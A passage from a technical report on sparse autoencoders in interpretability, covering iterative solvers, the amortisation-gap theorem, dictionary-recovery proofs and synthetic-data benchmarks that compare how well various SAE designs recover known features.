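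The full solver does much better with a far smaller penalty. The table shows ISTA on the same input with θ = 0.2 and η = ½, the largest step size that the eigenvalue rule allows here.

| Step | First atom | Second atom | Third atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.28 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 1.68 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
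| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |

The weights converge to 2 − θ on the third atom and zero on every other atom. A threshold of 0.2 is enough because the solver compares each atom with the residual, the part of the input not yet explained, rather than with the whole input. The final residual is (0.12, 0.16), and its dot products with the first two atoms are below 0.2, so their weights stay at zero.

Most of the steps move weight from the first two atoms to the third. This shift hardly changes the reconstruction, so only the penalty drives it, and does so slowly. Halving θ would give a more accurate final weight of 1.9 but take about twice as many steps.

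FISTA, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, speeds this up with momentum. Before each step it pushes the code further in the direction in which it last moved, from z_k to

z_k + ((t_k − 1)/t_{k+1})(z_k − z_{k−1})

where t₁ = 1 and t_{k+1} = (1 + √(1 + 4t_k²))/2. The multiplier rises from 0 towards 1, so the code gathers speed along any direction in which it keeps moving. On the same example FISTA silences both wrong atoms by step 17 instead of step 46, then overshoots 1.8 slightly before settling. The guarantees differ in the same way. After k steps, ISTA's loss is within a constant times 1/k of the best, and FISTA's within a constant times 1/k². The extra work per step is negligible.

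### Free encoder weights do not rescue the case

An SAE isn't obliged to use the transposed dictionary, and the tilted row (1, −0.75) read the first atom correctly on inputs with one active atom. The third atom has no such row, because it is a positive combination of the other two:

(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1)

Let the third unit have any row w and any bias c. If it is to stay silent on the first two atoms at every strength, neither c nor the dot product of w with either atom can be positive. The dot product of w with the third atom is 0.6 times one of those dot products plus 0.8 times the other, so it can't be positive either, and the unit is silent on its own atom too.

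A bias helps a little if strengths cannot exceed T. The best choice is a row proportional to (1, 1), with the threshold equal to the value that each of the first two atoms alone produces at strength T. The unit then fires on its own atom only at strengths above T/1.4, or about 0.71T.

The same holds in higher dimensions. James Wendel proved in 1962 that randomly placed atoms almost certainly surround the origin once there are well over twice as many atoms as dimensions. Each atom is then a positive combination of the others, so every unit in a wide SAE responds to some wrong atom and needs a threshold.

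In high dimensions the threshold can be modest, though. With 65,536 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, 40 of them active at strength 1, and an encoder that uses the transposed dictionary, the cross-talk on an inactive unit has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A threshold of 0.4 lets through about two false alarms per input but misses every feature weaker than about 0.4. One pass therefore detects strong features fairly well and faint ones badly, and it estimates the active weights with an error of about 0.1 each. Real atoms with related directions would make all of this worse.

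### The amortisation-gap theorem

The example above had one active atom at a time. With two, exact recovery becomes impossible for any overcomplete dictionary, as O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that:

- there are m true features, and any combination of up to K of them can be active, where K is at least 2;
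- a linear map with restricted isometry takes the codes into d dimensions, with d smaller than m, so that an ideal solver could recover each code up to sign;
- the encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU.

The theorem says that such an encoder must have a non-zero amortisation gap, which means that it gets some of these codes wrong.

In the proof, let W be the encoder matrix and D the true dictionary. The entry of WD in row i and column j is the dot product of unit i's encoder row with atom j, which measures how much atom j contributes to unit i. Suppose atom i is active alone with weight a, and unit i correctly outputs a. If atom j is then added, unit i should still output a, so atom j's contribution must be exactly zero. The same argument applies to every pair of distinct atoms, so WD is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal and therefore has rank m. But W acts on d-dimensional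 inputs, so WD has rank at most d, which contradicts this because d is less than m.

This is where K ≥ 2 matters. If atoms only ever occur alone, a leak can be negative and the ReLU hides it. The row (1, −0.75) relies on that. On (1, 1), the sum of the first two atoms, it gives 0.25 instead of 1. (That small dictionary doesn't satisfy the theorem's second assumption, so it illustrates only the mechanism.)

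O'Neill and colleagues say that the theorem also holds with biases but don't write out the proof, which is short. The bias is the same with and without atom j, so it cancels in the comparison and the leak must still be zero. The latent must also be inactive when atom j is the only active atom, so its bias must be zero or less, which keeps the diagonal entries positive.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all either pass a unit's input through unchanged or set it to zero. For any such rule, as for ReLU, the leak must be zero if the encoder reads atom i's weight correctly both with and without atom j. So a TopK encoder may pick exactly the right atoms on every input, but it can't also get all of their weights right.

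The theorem is a worst-case statement. A single wrong code is enough to make the gap non-zero, and the proof doesn't establish how large the gap is or how often it matters. The gap is non-zero whether an encoder is off by 1% on every input or returns nonsense. The theorem also applies only to encoders that make a single pass. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the argument about rank doesn't apply to an encoder with several layers or a solver that runs for several steps.

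### When training provably finds the dictionary

An algorithm can learn the correct dictionary from imperfect codes, because errors in the codes can average out over many examples. Proofs of this kind exist for several classical algorithms.

Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright (2012) studied dictionaries with exactly as many atoms as dimensions. Put the examples in the columns of a matrix X and their codes in the columns of Z, so that X = DZ. Since D is invertible, every row of Z is a weighted sum of rows of X. The rows of Z are also very sparse, so their algorithm finds them by using a series of linear programs to search for the sparsest such sums. It works with high probability for random codes with up to about √d active atoms. An overcomplete dictionary has no inverse, so the rows of Z are generally not weighted sums of rows of X, and this search cannot find them.

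Alekh Agarwal and colleagues (2014) analyzed a method for learning overcomplete dictionaries that alternates between solving for the codes with an L1 solver and updating the atoms by least squares. They proved that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round if the dictionary has restricted isometry and every atom starts within a constant times 1/k² of its target, where k is the number of active atoms. With 40 active atoms, that distance is a constant times 1/1,600, so a separate procedure has to find a good starting point first.

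Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2015) proved the recovery result that applies most closely to SAEs. One of their algorithms computes codes in a single pass by multiplying the input by the transposed dictionary and setting everything below a threshold to zero. It then adjusts the atoms slightly to reduce the reconstruction error. From a reasonable starting point, the atoms converge to the true ones up to a small error, which a modified update removes. In d dimensions, the proof allows roughly √d active atoms per input, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, √d is 64. A one-pass encoder can therefore be good enough to learn a dictionary even though it can't compute every code exactly. But the proof assumes that the atoms are nearly perpendicular, that active weights are never close to zero, and that weights are positive as often as negative, so that cross-talk cancels on average. Non-negative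 SAE codes don't satisfy the last assumption.

Akshay Rangamani and colleagues (2018) showed that the gradient of a ReLU autoencoder's squared loss almost vanishes near the true dictionary. The true dictionary is therefore nearly a stationary point of the loss, but this doesn't show that training reaches it. Thanh Nguyen and colleagues (2019) proved that gradient descent recovers the dictionary, including for non-negative codes, if the encoder and decoder share weights and start near the true dictionary. As O'Neill and colleagues observe, such results don't conflict with the amortisation-gap theorem, because they guarantee success on most randomly drawn codes, not all.

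None of these proofs covers an SAE with a separately trained encoder that starts from random directions.

### Shrinking and vanishing features

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study what happens when features are not very sparse. They use a simplified SAE whose encoder is the transposed decoder, with no biases and no L1 penalty. They argue that its best solution copies the true dictionary, then show that the codes can still be badly wrong.

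In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The second and third mostly cancel, which leaves the vector (0.5, 0.2), and the encoder returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The strongest feature has shrunk from 1 to 0.2 and now looks weaker than the first. They call this feature shrinking. The encoder doesn't cause it, because the code rebuilds the vector perfectly and no solver could tell from the vector alone that two large features had cancelled.

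Their other example separates the two causes better. Three features point in directions 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so any method loses 0.3 of each, and the best possible code is (0.4, 0.2, 0). The encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). The third feature disappears because of the data, but the second disappears because a single pass can't separate its signal from the first feature's cross-talk.

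The general claim behind the examples doesn't hold as stated. The proof checks only a condition for a stationary point, not for a minimum. With at least twice as many atoms as dimensions, a dictionary can include every coordinate axis and its opposite, which is enough to reconstruct every vector exactly, whatever the true features are. So if copying the true dictionary leaves any error, it is not the best solution.

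Cui and colleagues also prove that the true dictionary gives zero error and exactly the right codes if no two features have a positive dot product and features are so rare that at most one is active on almost every input. The ReLU then removes all the cross-talk, because none of it is positive. But at most 2d directions in d dimensions can avoid positive dot products with each other, so the result covers only mild superposition. They further claim that the solution is unique when the SAE has as many atoms as there are features, but four features along the positive and negative axes of a plane are a counterexample. If all four atoms are rotated by 45 degrees, the SAE still reconstructs every vector, though it now needs two atoms where one would do. An L1 penalty would be higher for this rotated solution, but they left the penalty out.

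One identity in the paper explains why a low loss is such weak evidence. If e is the error in the code, the reconstruction error is

‖De‖² = ‖e‖² + eᵀ(DᵀD − I)e

and the last term can cancel most of the first. In the example with two cancelling features, e is (0, 0.8, 0.8), yet De is zero. Cui and colleagues propose to shift the balance by giving some coordinates of the activation vector less weight in the loss, namely those where more features overlap. On Pythia-160M this raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. It can't expose an error for which De is exactly zero, since reweighting zero leaves zero.

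### Places where training can stop

Tang and colleagues let the encoder and decoder differ, and simplify the loss instead. They replace it with a sum over features, each presented alone:

M₁‖d₁ − D̂σ(Wd₁)‖² + M₂‖d₂ − D̂σ(Wd₂)‖² + …

Here the d's are the true directions, D̂ is the learned dictionary, σ is the activation rule, and each M depends on how often and how strongly a feature occurs alone. They state a bound on the error of this approximation for inputs with at most one active feature on average. The bound is informative only when most inputs have no active feature. At an average of exactly one, it equals the largest loss that any input can have. Language-model SAEs typically have dozens of active atoms per input, so the analysis is best read as showing what can go wrong even in the easiest case.

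The simplified loss is zero whenever each feature is rebuilt correctly on its own, so a dictionary of rotated directions can reach zero loss without containing any true feature. Training can also get stuck at a nonzero loss. Suppose two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has two units. The first unit has encoder row (1, 1) and decoder column (½, ½), so it fires on both features and rebuilds each as (½, ½). The second never fires. If both M's are 1, the loss is 1, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower it unless the second unit starts firing.

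Devoting the first unit to one feature would also give a loss of 1, because it would rebuild that feature perfectly and miss the other completely. So while the other unit is dead, a unit that represents one feature does no better than one that mixes both. This could explain why Bricken and colleagues' practice of resetting dead atoms works. Tang and colleagues tried it on an SAE with 131,072 atoms for Llama 3.1 8B and got a lower final loss than without resets. That fits the explanation, but having more working atoms would probably lower the loss anyway.

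Tang and colleagues prove that the loss has "partial minima", points where no change to the encoder or decoder matrix alone lowers it. These exist for a wide range of groupings in which each unit responds to its own group of features and at least one group has several members. Absorption is a special case. If a unit can respond to four breeds of dog at one partial minimum, there is another where one breed has its own unit and the original unit responds to the other three. Gradient descent changes both matrices together, so it may not stop at some of these points. Tang and colleagues list as a limitation that they don't guarantee where gradient training ends up.

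Feature anchoring adds a penalty that ties some encoder rows and decoder columns to directions known in advance, such as the average activation for a labelled class. This narrows the set of solutions, but it requires labels, which nobody has for the features they hope to discover.

### What the alternative encoders change

Most designs keep the single pass but replace the ReLU with another rule, while others use more computation. The table shows the results of applying several of these designs to the third atom at strengths 2 and 1, with the transposed dictionary as encoder weights where an encoder is needed.

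| Encoder | Code for (1.2, 1.6) | Code for (0.6, 0.8) | Matrix multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, threshold 1.7 | (0, 0, 0.3) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.7 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Matching pursuit | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1) | About 1 per atom picked |
| ISTA, θ = 0.2 | (0, 0, 1.8) | (0, 0, 0.8) | About 2 per step |

**JumpReLU and gated units** decide whether an atom fires separately from how strongly it fires. A JumpReLU leaves any value above its threshold unchanged, so it can silence the wrong atoms without reducing the right one's coefficient. A gated SAE computes two versions of each unit's input, one for the decision and one for the size. They differ only in scale and bias, so the second version adds few parameters. Both designs still miss features too faint to pass the threshold. The jump from off to on has no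 useful gradient, so JumpReLU training smooths it when computing gradients, and gated training adds a loss term.

**TopK** keeps the k atoms with the largest dot products, so doubling the input doubles the code, and the faint version of the third atom survives. Its weakness is that k is the same for every input. With k = 2, it also keeps the second atom for the input (1.2, 1.6), at its full dot product of 1.6, so the reconstruction is (1.2, 3.2). BatchTopK lets the number of atoms vary between inputs, but during training an input's code then depends on the other inputs in its batch.

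**Signed codes**, as in AbsTopK, let one atom represent both ends of an axis, but they can also let negative cross-talk into the code. The row (1, −0.75) gives −0.75t on t times the second atom. A ReLU sets this to zero, while a signed encoder could output it as though it were a real negative weight. For a signed unit to output zero on the other atoms at every strength, its row must be perpendicular to all of them, which generally isn't possible in an overcomplete dictionary.

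Like ISTA, matching-pursuit encoders compare later atoms with a residual, the part of the input not yet reconstructed. They can stop once the residual is small enough, but they can't undo a bad first pick. Picking 40 atoms takes about 40 times as many multiplications as an ordinary encoder, and the picks must happen one after another, which is inefficient on graphics processors.

**Per-input solvers** such as ISTA and FISTA revise all the weights together, so they can correct early mistakes. They take the most compute, and an L1 solver also needs a refit to undo its shrinkage. Running a solver only after training, on a finished SAE's dictionary, avoids the extra compute during training, but the columns are still the ones learned with the one-pass encoder.

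An encoder with a hidden layer uses more computation than a linear encoder but less than an iterative solver. O'Neill and colleagues trained all three on GPT-2 Small, with 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions. Based on the number of weights, their two-layer encoder needs about 11 times as many multiplications per input as the linear encoder, and their solver, run for 100 steps, needs about 200 times as many as the linear encoder. They had GPT-4o describe 500 atoms per method and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the atoms fire. The median score was 0.83 for the two-layer encoder and about 0.6 for both the linear encoder and the solver.

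The score is evidence against the concern that stronger encoders make atoms harder to interpret, but it doesn't settle Bricken and colleagues' worry about structure that the language model can't use. The solver's result is less informative. It used about 19 atoms per input after discarding tiny weights, compared with the SAE's 36, and its reconstruction error was higher (0.070 compared with 0.061). O'Neill and colleagues attributed its low score to unoptimised training.

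## Recovery tests on artificial data with a known dictionary

In cases these proofs don't cover, one can still train on data built from a known dictionary and check whether training recovers it. Olshausen and Field did this in 1996 with images made of gratings and striped patches. At least five papers did it with SAEs in 2026, and their results range from almost no recovery to almost complete recovery.

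### How to build and score a test

The recipe is much the same everywhere:

1. Draw more random unit vectors than the space has dimensions. These are the true features.
2. For each sample, pick a few features at random and give each a random positive strength.
3. Multiply each active feature by its strength and add up the results. The SAE trains on these sums and never sees the features or the strengths.
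4. Compare the decoder's columns with the true features.

The order of the atoms is arbitrary, so they must first be matched to the features. The simplest method scores each true feature by its highest cosine similarity with any atom, but this can overstate how well an SAE has recovered the features. Take the earlier features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the learned atoms are (1, 0), (0.32, 0.95) and (−1, 0). The second atom lies halfway between the second and third features and has a cosine of 0.95 with each. The three features therefore score 1, 0.95 and 0.95, an average of 0.97, even though the SAE has learned only one of them. One-to-one matching uses each atom only once, and the best assignment, which the Hungarian algorithm finds quickly, averages 0.65.

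Cosines also need a baseline, because the nearest of many random atoms will have a cosine above zero with a given feature by chance. With 256 random atoms in 64 dimensions, that cosine is typically about a third. With 12,288 random atoms in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.14.

To score the codes, one correlates each atom's weights with each feature's true strengths over many samples, and again matches atoms to features one to one. Correlation ignores scale, so a code whose weights are all half their true size still scores 1. A low correlation can come from wrong columns or from an encoder that gives good columns the wrong weights, and the column cosines help to tell these apart.

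### Why good reconstruction proves little

A large dictionary can reconstruct data fairly well with the wrong atoms, even when only a few can be active, because its atoms point in so many directions. With 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the atom closest to an arbitrary vector has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, and subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Later picks remove a somewhat smaller share of what remains, because the best-placed atoms are picked first. But even at 8% per pick, twenty picks leave only about 19% of the squared length. By this rough calculation, matching pursuit with random atoms could explain around 80% of the variance.

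If the codes aren't sparse, good reconstruction is even weaker evidence that the dictionary has been recovered. Any 64 linearly independent vectors can be combined to give any vector in 64 dimensions. Requiring non-negative weights makes this harder, but a dictionary of several hundred atoms usually still contains a set that can be combined to give the required vector.

### Thirty-two features per dimension

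In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) thought that earlier artificial tests were too easy because they typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions. They put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave every SAE 3,200 atoms and a target L0 of 20 to match the data, so that wrong settings could not explain a failure to recover features. They counted a feature as recovered if any atom had a cosine above 0.8 with it, a lenient form of matching.

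When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs failed almost completely: BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which must also reconstruct each input from its first few atoms alone). These three explained roughly 67% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them on the same data.

Korznikov and colleagues describe explaining 67% of the variance as reasonably strong reconstruction. The random dictionary above might explain more with a good solver, and the true features with their true strengths would explain 100%, because the data contain no noise. In this test, the low figure was therefore a sign that the autoencoder might not have recovered the features. On a real model, the same figure would be harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much variance a correct dictionary would explain.

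In a second version, the features' frequencies varied widely, from about 6% of inputs down to about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. These shares overstate the loss in one respect, because the most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all activity and the most common 43% for about 99%. TopK may therefore have had correct atoms for almost all the activity, yet it reconstructed the data rather badly, which suggests that the problem was in its codes.

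Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's recovery principle predicts that sparse autoencoders will find common features first. But their theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold every feature, and the dictionaries in these tests had room for all of them.

### Near-perfect reconstruction and no recovery

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) followed a protocol that Lionel Levine had published as an open problem in a research agenda on superposition. The protocol uses 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about 8 active at a time. In some settings the features form pairs in which a child fires only when its parent does. Plascencia wanted to find out when an SAE recovers both features and when it merges them into one atom.

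The SAEs were plain ReLU models with an L1 penalty. Plascencia trained 200 of them, 20 from different starting points in each of ten settings, and counted a run as successful only if each of the 256 features had its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95. No run succeeded, and none merged a pair of features. In the best setting, which had 512 atoms instead of 256, an average of 3.6% of the features met the threshold.

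Loosening this strict criterion wouldn't change the result much. The median feature's best cosine similarity with any atom was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, which is clearly better than chance but far from a match. At the most favourable penalty with 256 atoms, about 23 features had an atom with a cosine above 0.90.

Reconstruction, meanwhile, was almost perfect because the learned codes had between 75 and 123 active atoms on average in a space of only 64 dimensions. The true codes had between 4 and 8. The count includes any weight above 10⁻⁸, so some of these atoms may have contributed almost nothing. In these runs the reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand updates, after which the L1 penalty turned the atoms towards the true features only very slowly.

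Training for twice as many updates in one setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then ran the protocol's whole grid with the optimiser that people normally use for SAEs, which takes less compute. These 3,300 additional runs again showed no full recovery and no merging, though a third of them had only 128 atoms and so couldn't have recovered all 256 true features. All the runs used the same true features and the same kind of SAE, without resets for dead atoms, so they are thorough evidence about only one rather old-fashioned design.

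### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested this by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with a solver. The solver started from zero in one version and from the SAE's own codes in another. The data had between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 active and with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Changing how the codes were computed made little difference, and all three methods gave correlations of about 0.15 to 0.4 with the true codes. A solver that had learned its own dictionary reached roughly 0.75 to 0.95 when there weren't too many features, and a solver with the true dictionary stayed at 0.95 or above at every size. Changing the solver's penalty over three orders of magnitude didn't close the gap, and correcting the lengths of the decoder's columns had no effect, so the error was in their directions.

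The encoders also rarely picked the right atoms. With 5,000 features and 10 of them active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 atoms, of which fewer than 1% were right. The TopK SAE activated the correct number, but only about 3% of them were right.

TopK was an exception on small problems. With 100 features, its columns had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones. A solver that used these columns reached a code correlation of about 0.87 before any further learning, even on combinations of features missing from the training data. Dictionary learning that started from TopK's columns took about 5 rounds to reach a level that took about 50 from a random start. It is unclear whether TopK remains an exception on larger problems. The paper's text gives a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.35 for SAEs with 5,000 features and states that TopK's advantage disappears, but one figure caption puts TopK above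 0.9 at all sizes.

Choi and colleagues ran a similar swap on larger problems, with 768 dimensions, 60 active features on average and a million samples. Their result is easier to interpret. The table gives their scores for equally common features. In each pair of code correlations, the first is for the SAE's own encoder and the second is for a solver using the same columns.

| Features | ReLU: column cosine | ReLU: code correlation | TopK: column cosine | TopK: code correlation |
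|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 → 0.95 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 → 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.67 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.02 → 0.02 |

With 3,072 features both SAEs have found the dictionary, and nearly all the remaining error comes from the encoder, so a solver removes most of it. With 12,288 they haven't, and TopK's columns are hardly better than random. A solver can't rescue those. So *Stop Probing, Start Coding* is right to blame the dictionary where the dictionary has failed, but that isn't a general fact about SAEs. (Nor is TopK's superiority. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its hard limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, yet here it collapses sooner than the ReLU.)

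Choi and colleagues also made some features much more common than others, following Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. SAE recovery got worse as the distribution became steeper. Their own method, which uses a solver throughout training, recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of size and steepness.

### Adding correlation and hierarchy

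Features fire more or less independently in all these tests, apart from Plascencia's pairs and the combinations that *Stop Probing, Start Coding* withholds. Real features surely don't behave like that. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a benchmark with more of the structure one would expect from language. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average and frequencies that follow Zipf's law. About two thirds of the features sit in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, siblings can't fire together, and a child's strength scales with its parent's. Weak random correlations link features beyond the trees.

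Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the SAEs only 4,096 atoms because, they argue, SAEs for language models are always narrower than the unknown list of features. They match atoms to features one to one and average the cosines, so the best possible score is still 1. They call this average MCC, but *Stop Probing, Start Coding* and Choi and colleagues use that abbreviation for the correlation of codes, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

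No design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs had the best decoder columns and the most accurate firing, despite poor reconstruction. SAEs with a matching-pursuit encoder reconstructed better without learning the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs exploit "superposition noise", the small overlaps between features that aren't perpendicular. The encoder chooses each atom to fit what the earlier picks left over, so it can use an atom to cover a remainder unrelated to that atom's feature. Training then presumably adapts the atoms to fit these remainders.

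They take this as a hint that more expressive encoders overfit easily, which could explain why the simple linear encoder is so hard to beat. The success of Choi and colleagues' solver seems to conflict with this, but their dictionaries had enough atoms for every feature. Here there were only 4,096 atoms for 16,384 features, so most features couldn't have their own atom. Whenever one of those features fires, it leaves a remainder that no correct atom could explain, and a stronger encoder will fit a wrong atom to it. Matching pursuit also can't revise an early choice, while Choi and colleagues' solver adjusts all the weights together.

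Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four SAEs on this benchmark. With k = 20, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the average feature had a cosine of 0.64 with its nearest atom. The other three explained 77–84%, with cosines of 0.31 to 0.44. Matryoshka came last, although it came first in the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that Matryoshka SAEs do badly at low L0, apparently because of dead atoms. That weakness could explain the discrepancy, as could the two groups' different ways of scoring recovery. All four SAEs recovered more at k = 100, which is about three times the true number of active features.

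### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in nearly everything that might matter:

| Study | Dimensions | Features | Active | Frequencies | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | Equal, or spread over four orders of magnitude | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs |
| *Stop Probing, Start Coding* | Varied; 47 for 100 features | 50 to 10,000 | 10 in most runs | Roughly equal, with some combinations withheld | Four kinds of SAE, and solvers with learned, SAE-trained or true dictionaries |
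| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 4 to 8 | Equal, apart from rarer child features | ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty |
| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 3,072 to 12,288 | 60 | Equal, or Zipf with three exponents | Six kinds of SAE, and a solver throughout training |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | Zipf, with hierarchy and correlation | Five kinds of SAE, one with matching pursuit |

The number of dimensions is one possible explanation. By the earlier rule of thumb, a solver that has the true dictionary needs about 2k · ln(m/k) dimensions to find the codes when k out of m features are active. The next table gives this number for each set-up. It also gives √(k/d), which is roughly the ratio of the cross-talk on an encoder unit to a typical active feature if the encoder uses the transposed dictionary in d dimensions. Both columns were calculated for this report from the papers' published settings.

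| Set-up | Dimensions needed | Dimensions available | Cross-talk | What SAEs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues' | about 203 | 100 | 0.45 | Almost nothing, except TopK with equal frequencies |
| *Stop Probing, Start Coding*'s, 100 features | about 46 | 47 | 0.46 | Most of the dictionary with TopK, less with the others |
| Plascencia's, no nesting | about 55 | 64 | 0.35 | Almost nothing |
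| Choi and colleagues', 3,072 features | about 472 | 768 | 0.28 | Nearly the whole dictionary |
| Choi and colleagues', 12,288 features | about 639 | 768 | 0.28 | Little or nothing |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's | about 420 | 768 | 0.21 | Part of it |

Korznikov and colleagues' data have half as many dimensions as the rule requires. Even a solver given the true dictionary would probably fail to recover the codes from these data, and Korznikov and colleagues don't report trying one. The failure of the three SAEs is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because part of the task may have been impossible.

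But TopK found 99.9% of that dictionary, so the rule is a guide to recovering codes, not a limit on learning a dictionary. Each feature appears in many training samples, and errors in the codes can partly cancel when training averages over those samples, as they do in Arora and colleagues' proof for a one-pass encoder. Meeting the rule doesn't guarantee success either. Plascencia's SAEs had slightly more dimensions than the rule requires and failed, and Choi and colleagues' SAEs had more than enough at every size but failed at the larger ones.

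Cross-talk is a slightly better explanation. It is lower in the set-up where Choi and colleagues' SAEs succeeded than in the three smaller experiments, and it directly harms a one-pass encoder. It can't explain the collapse at 12,288 features, because k and d haven't changed, but more features do mean more inactive units that might fire by mistake and fewer examples of each feature to learn from.

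Plascencia's result is probably due in large part to the penalty. Choi and colleagues also trained ReLU SAEs, and at 3,072 features these found nearly the whole dictionary with about 67 active atoms, close to the true 60. Plascencia's SAEs had at least ten times too many active atoms, and training with a code that dense does little to make the atoms correct. None of the protocol's five penalties gave a sparse code, and the largest gave one of the densest, so raising the penalty within that range wouldn't have fixed the problem.

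### Do per-input solvers scale?

The results conflict most sharply over solvers. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that classical dictionary learning, which uses a solver to compute the codes, does well with a few hundred features, but that its code correlation falls to about 0.3 with 10,000. Choi and colleagues, however, report near-perfect results with 12,288 features.

The amount of data could explain much of this. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, the runs with varying numbers of features used 5,000 training samples. With 10 of 10,000 features active per sample, each feature appears about five times. The dictionary also has twice as many atoms as there are samples, so it could store every sample as an atom and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single atom. In Choi and colleagues' largest test with equally frequent features, each feature appears nearly 5,000 times.

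The paper's own results point the same way. In a separate experiment with 100 features, its solver-based method scored about 0.5 when it had 100 samples, or ten appearances per feature, and about 0.98 with 1,000 samples. The experimenters did not repeat this with thousands of features. (SAEs on the same 100 features hardly improved with up to 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU got worse, so a shortage of data doesn't excuse them.)

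The methods also differ, in that Choi and colleagues' version adds the refit and the penalty on similar atoms mentioned earlier. Running the plain solver on 10,000 features with a million samples would show how much of the difference comes from the data rather than the method.

Even if Choi and colleagues are right, a dictionary of 12,288 atoms is small for language models, on which people have trained SAEs with tens of millions. A solver's running time also grows quickly with the number of features. On a single graphics processor, the solver in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* took about as long as an SAE for up to 1,000 features, but as much as 6,000 seconds at the largest sizes, with only 5,000 samples to learn from.

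### What artificial data can't settle

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. The activations in their data really are sparse sums of fixed directions, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that a more realistic version of their test could only be harder.

This holds only if the artificial problem is no harder than the real one in other respects, and it may well be harder. A language model with 4,096 dimensions and 40 active features would have cross-talk of about 0.1 by the measure above, less than in any of these experiments. With 2,304 dimensions and 160 active features, a setting also in use, it would be about 0.26, similar to Choi and colleagues' data. Nobody knows how many features are active in a real model, so nobody can say which of these tests is closest to one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso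 estimate that the features in their data overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, but the comparison depends on how many features the model is assumed to have.

The artificial problems are also easier in ways that could matter more. All five draw the true directions at random, so "dog" would be no closer to "puppy" than to "tax law". If related features in a language model have related directions, the real dictionary contains clusters that these tests lack, and codes are hardest to determine within clusters. None of the generators includes noise, a dense component that isn't a sum of a few features, or a property represented along a circle. An SAE could score perfectly on all five tests and still fail on activations that contain any of these.

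SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns already seen in language models. In both settings, for example, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on other tests. This is some reason to think that rankings of SAE designs carry over from the benchmark to language models, but it doesn't show that an SAE that recovers 60% of the benchmark's features would recover 60% of a model's.

Some tests can't be run on artificial data. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that one can't check whether a person or a language model could label an atom, because the artificial features don't mean anything. One also can't change an atom's weight and watch what the network does, because there is no network. Artificial data can therefore show whether an SAE finds the directions that generated its inputs, but not whether a network computes with them.

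Researchers can measure agreement between runs on both artificial and real data. Across Choi and colleagues' artificial tests, agreement between two runs' columns correlated at 0.90 with how well the columns matched the true dictionary, and for codes the correlation was 0.99. On a real model, researchers have to infer recovery from agreement because the true dictionary is unknown.

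## When the sparsest dictionary is not the true one

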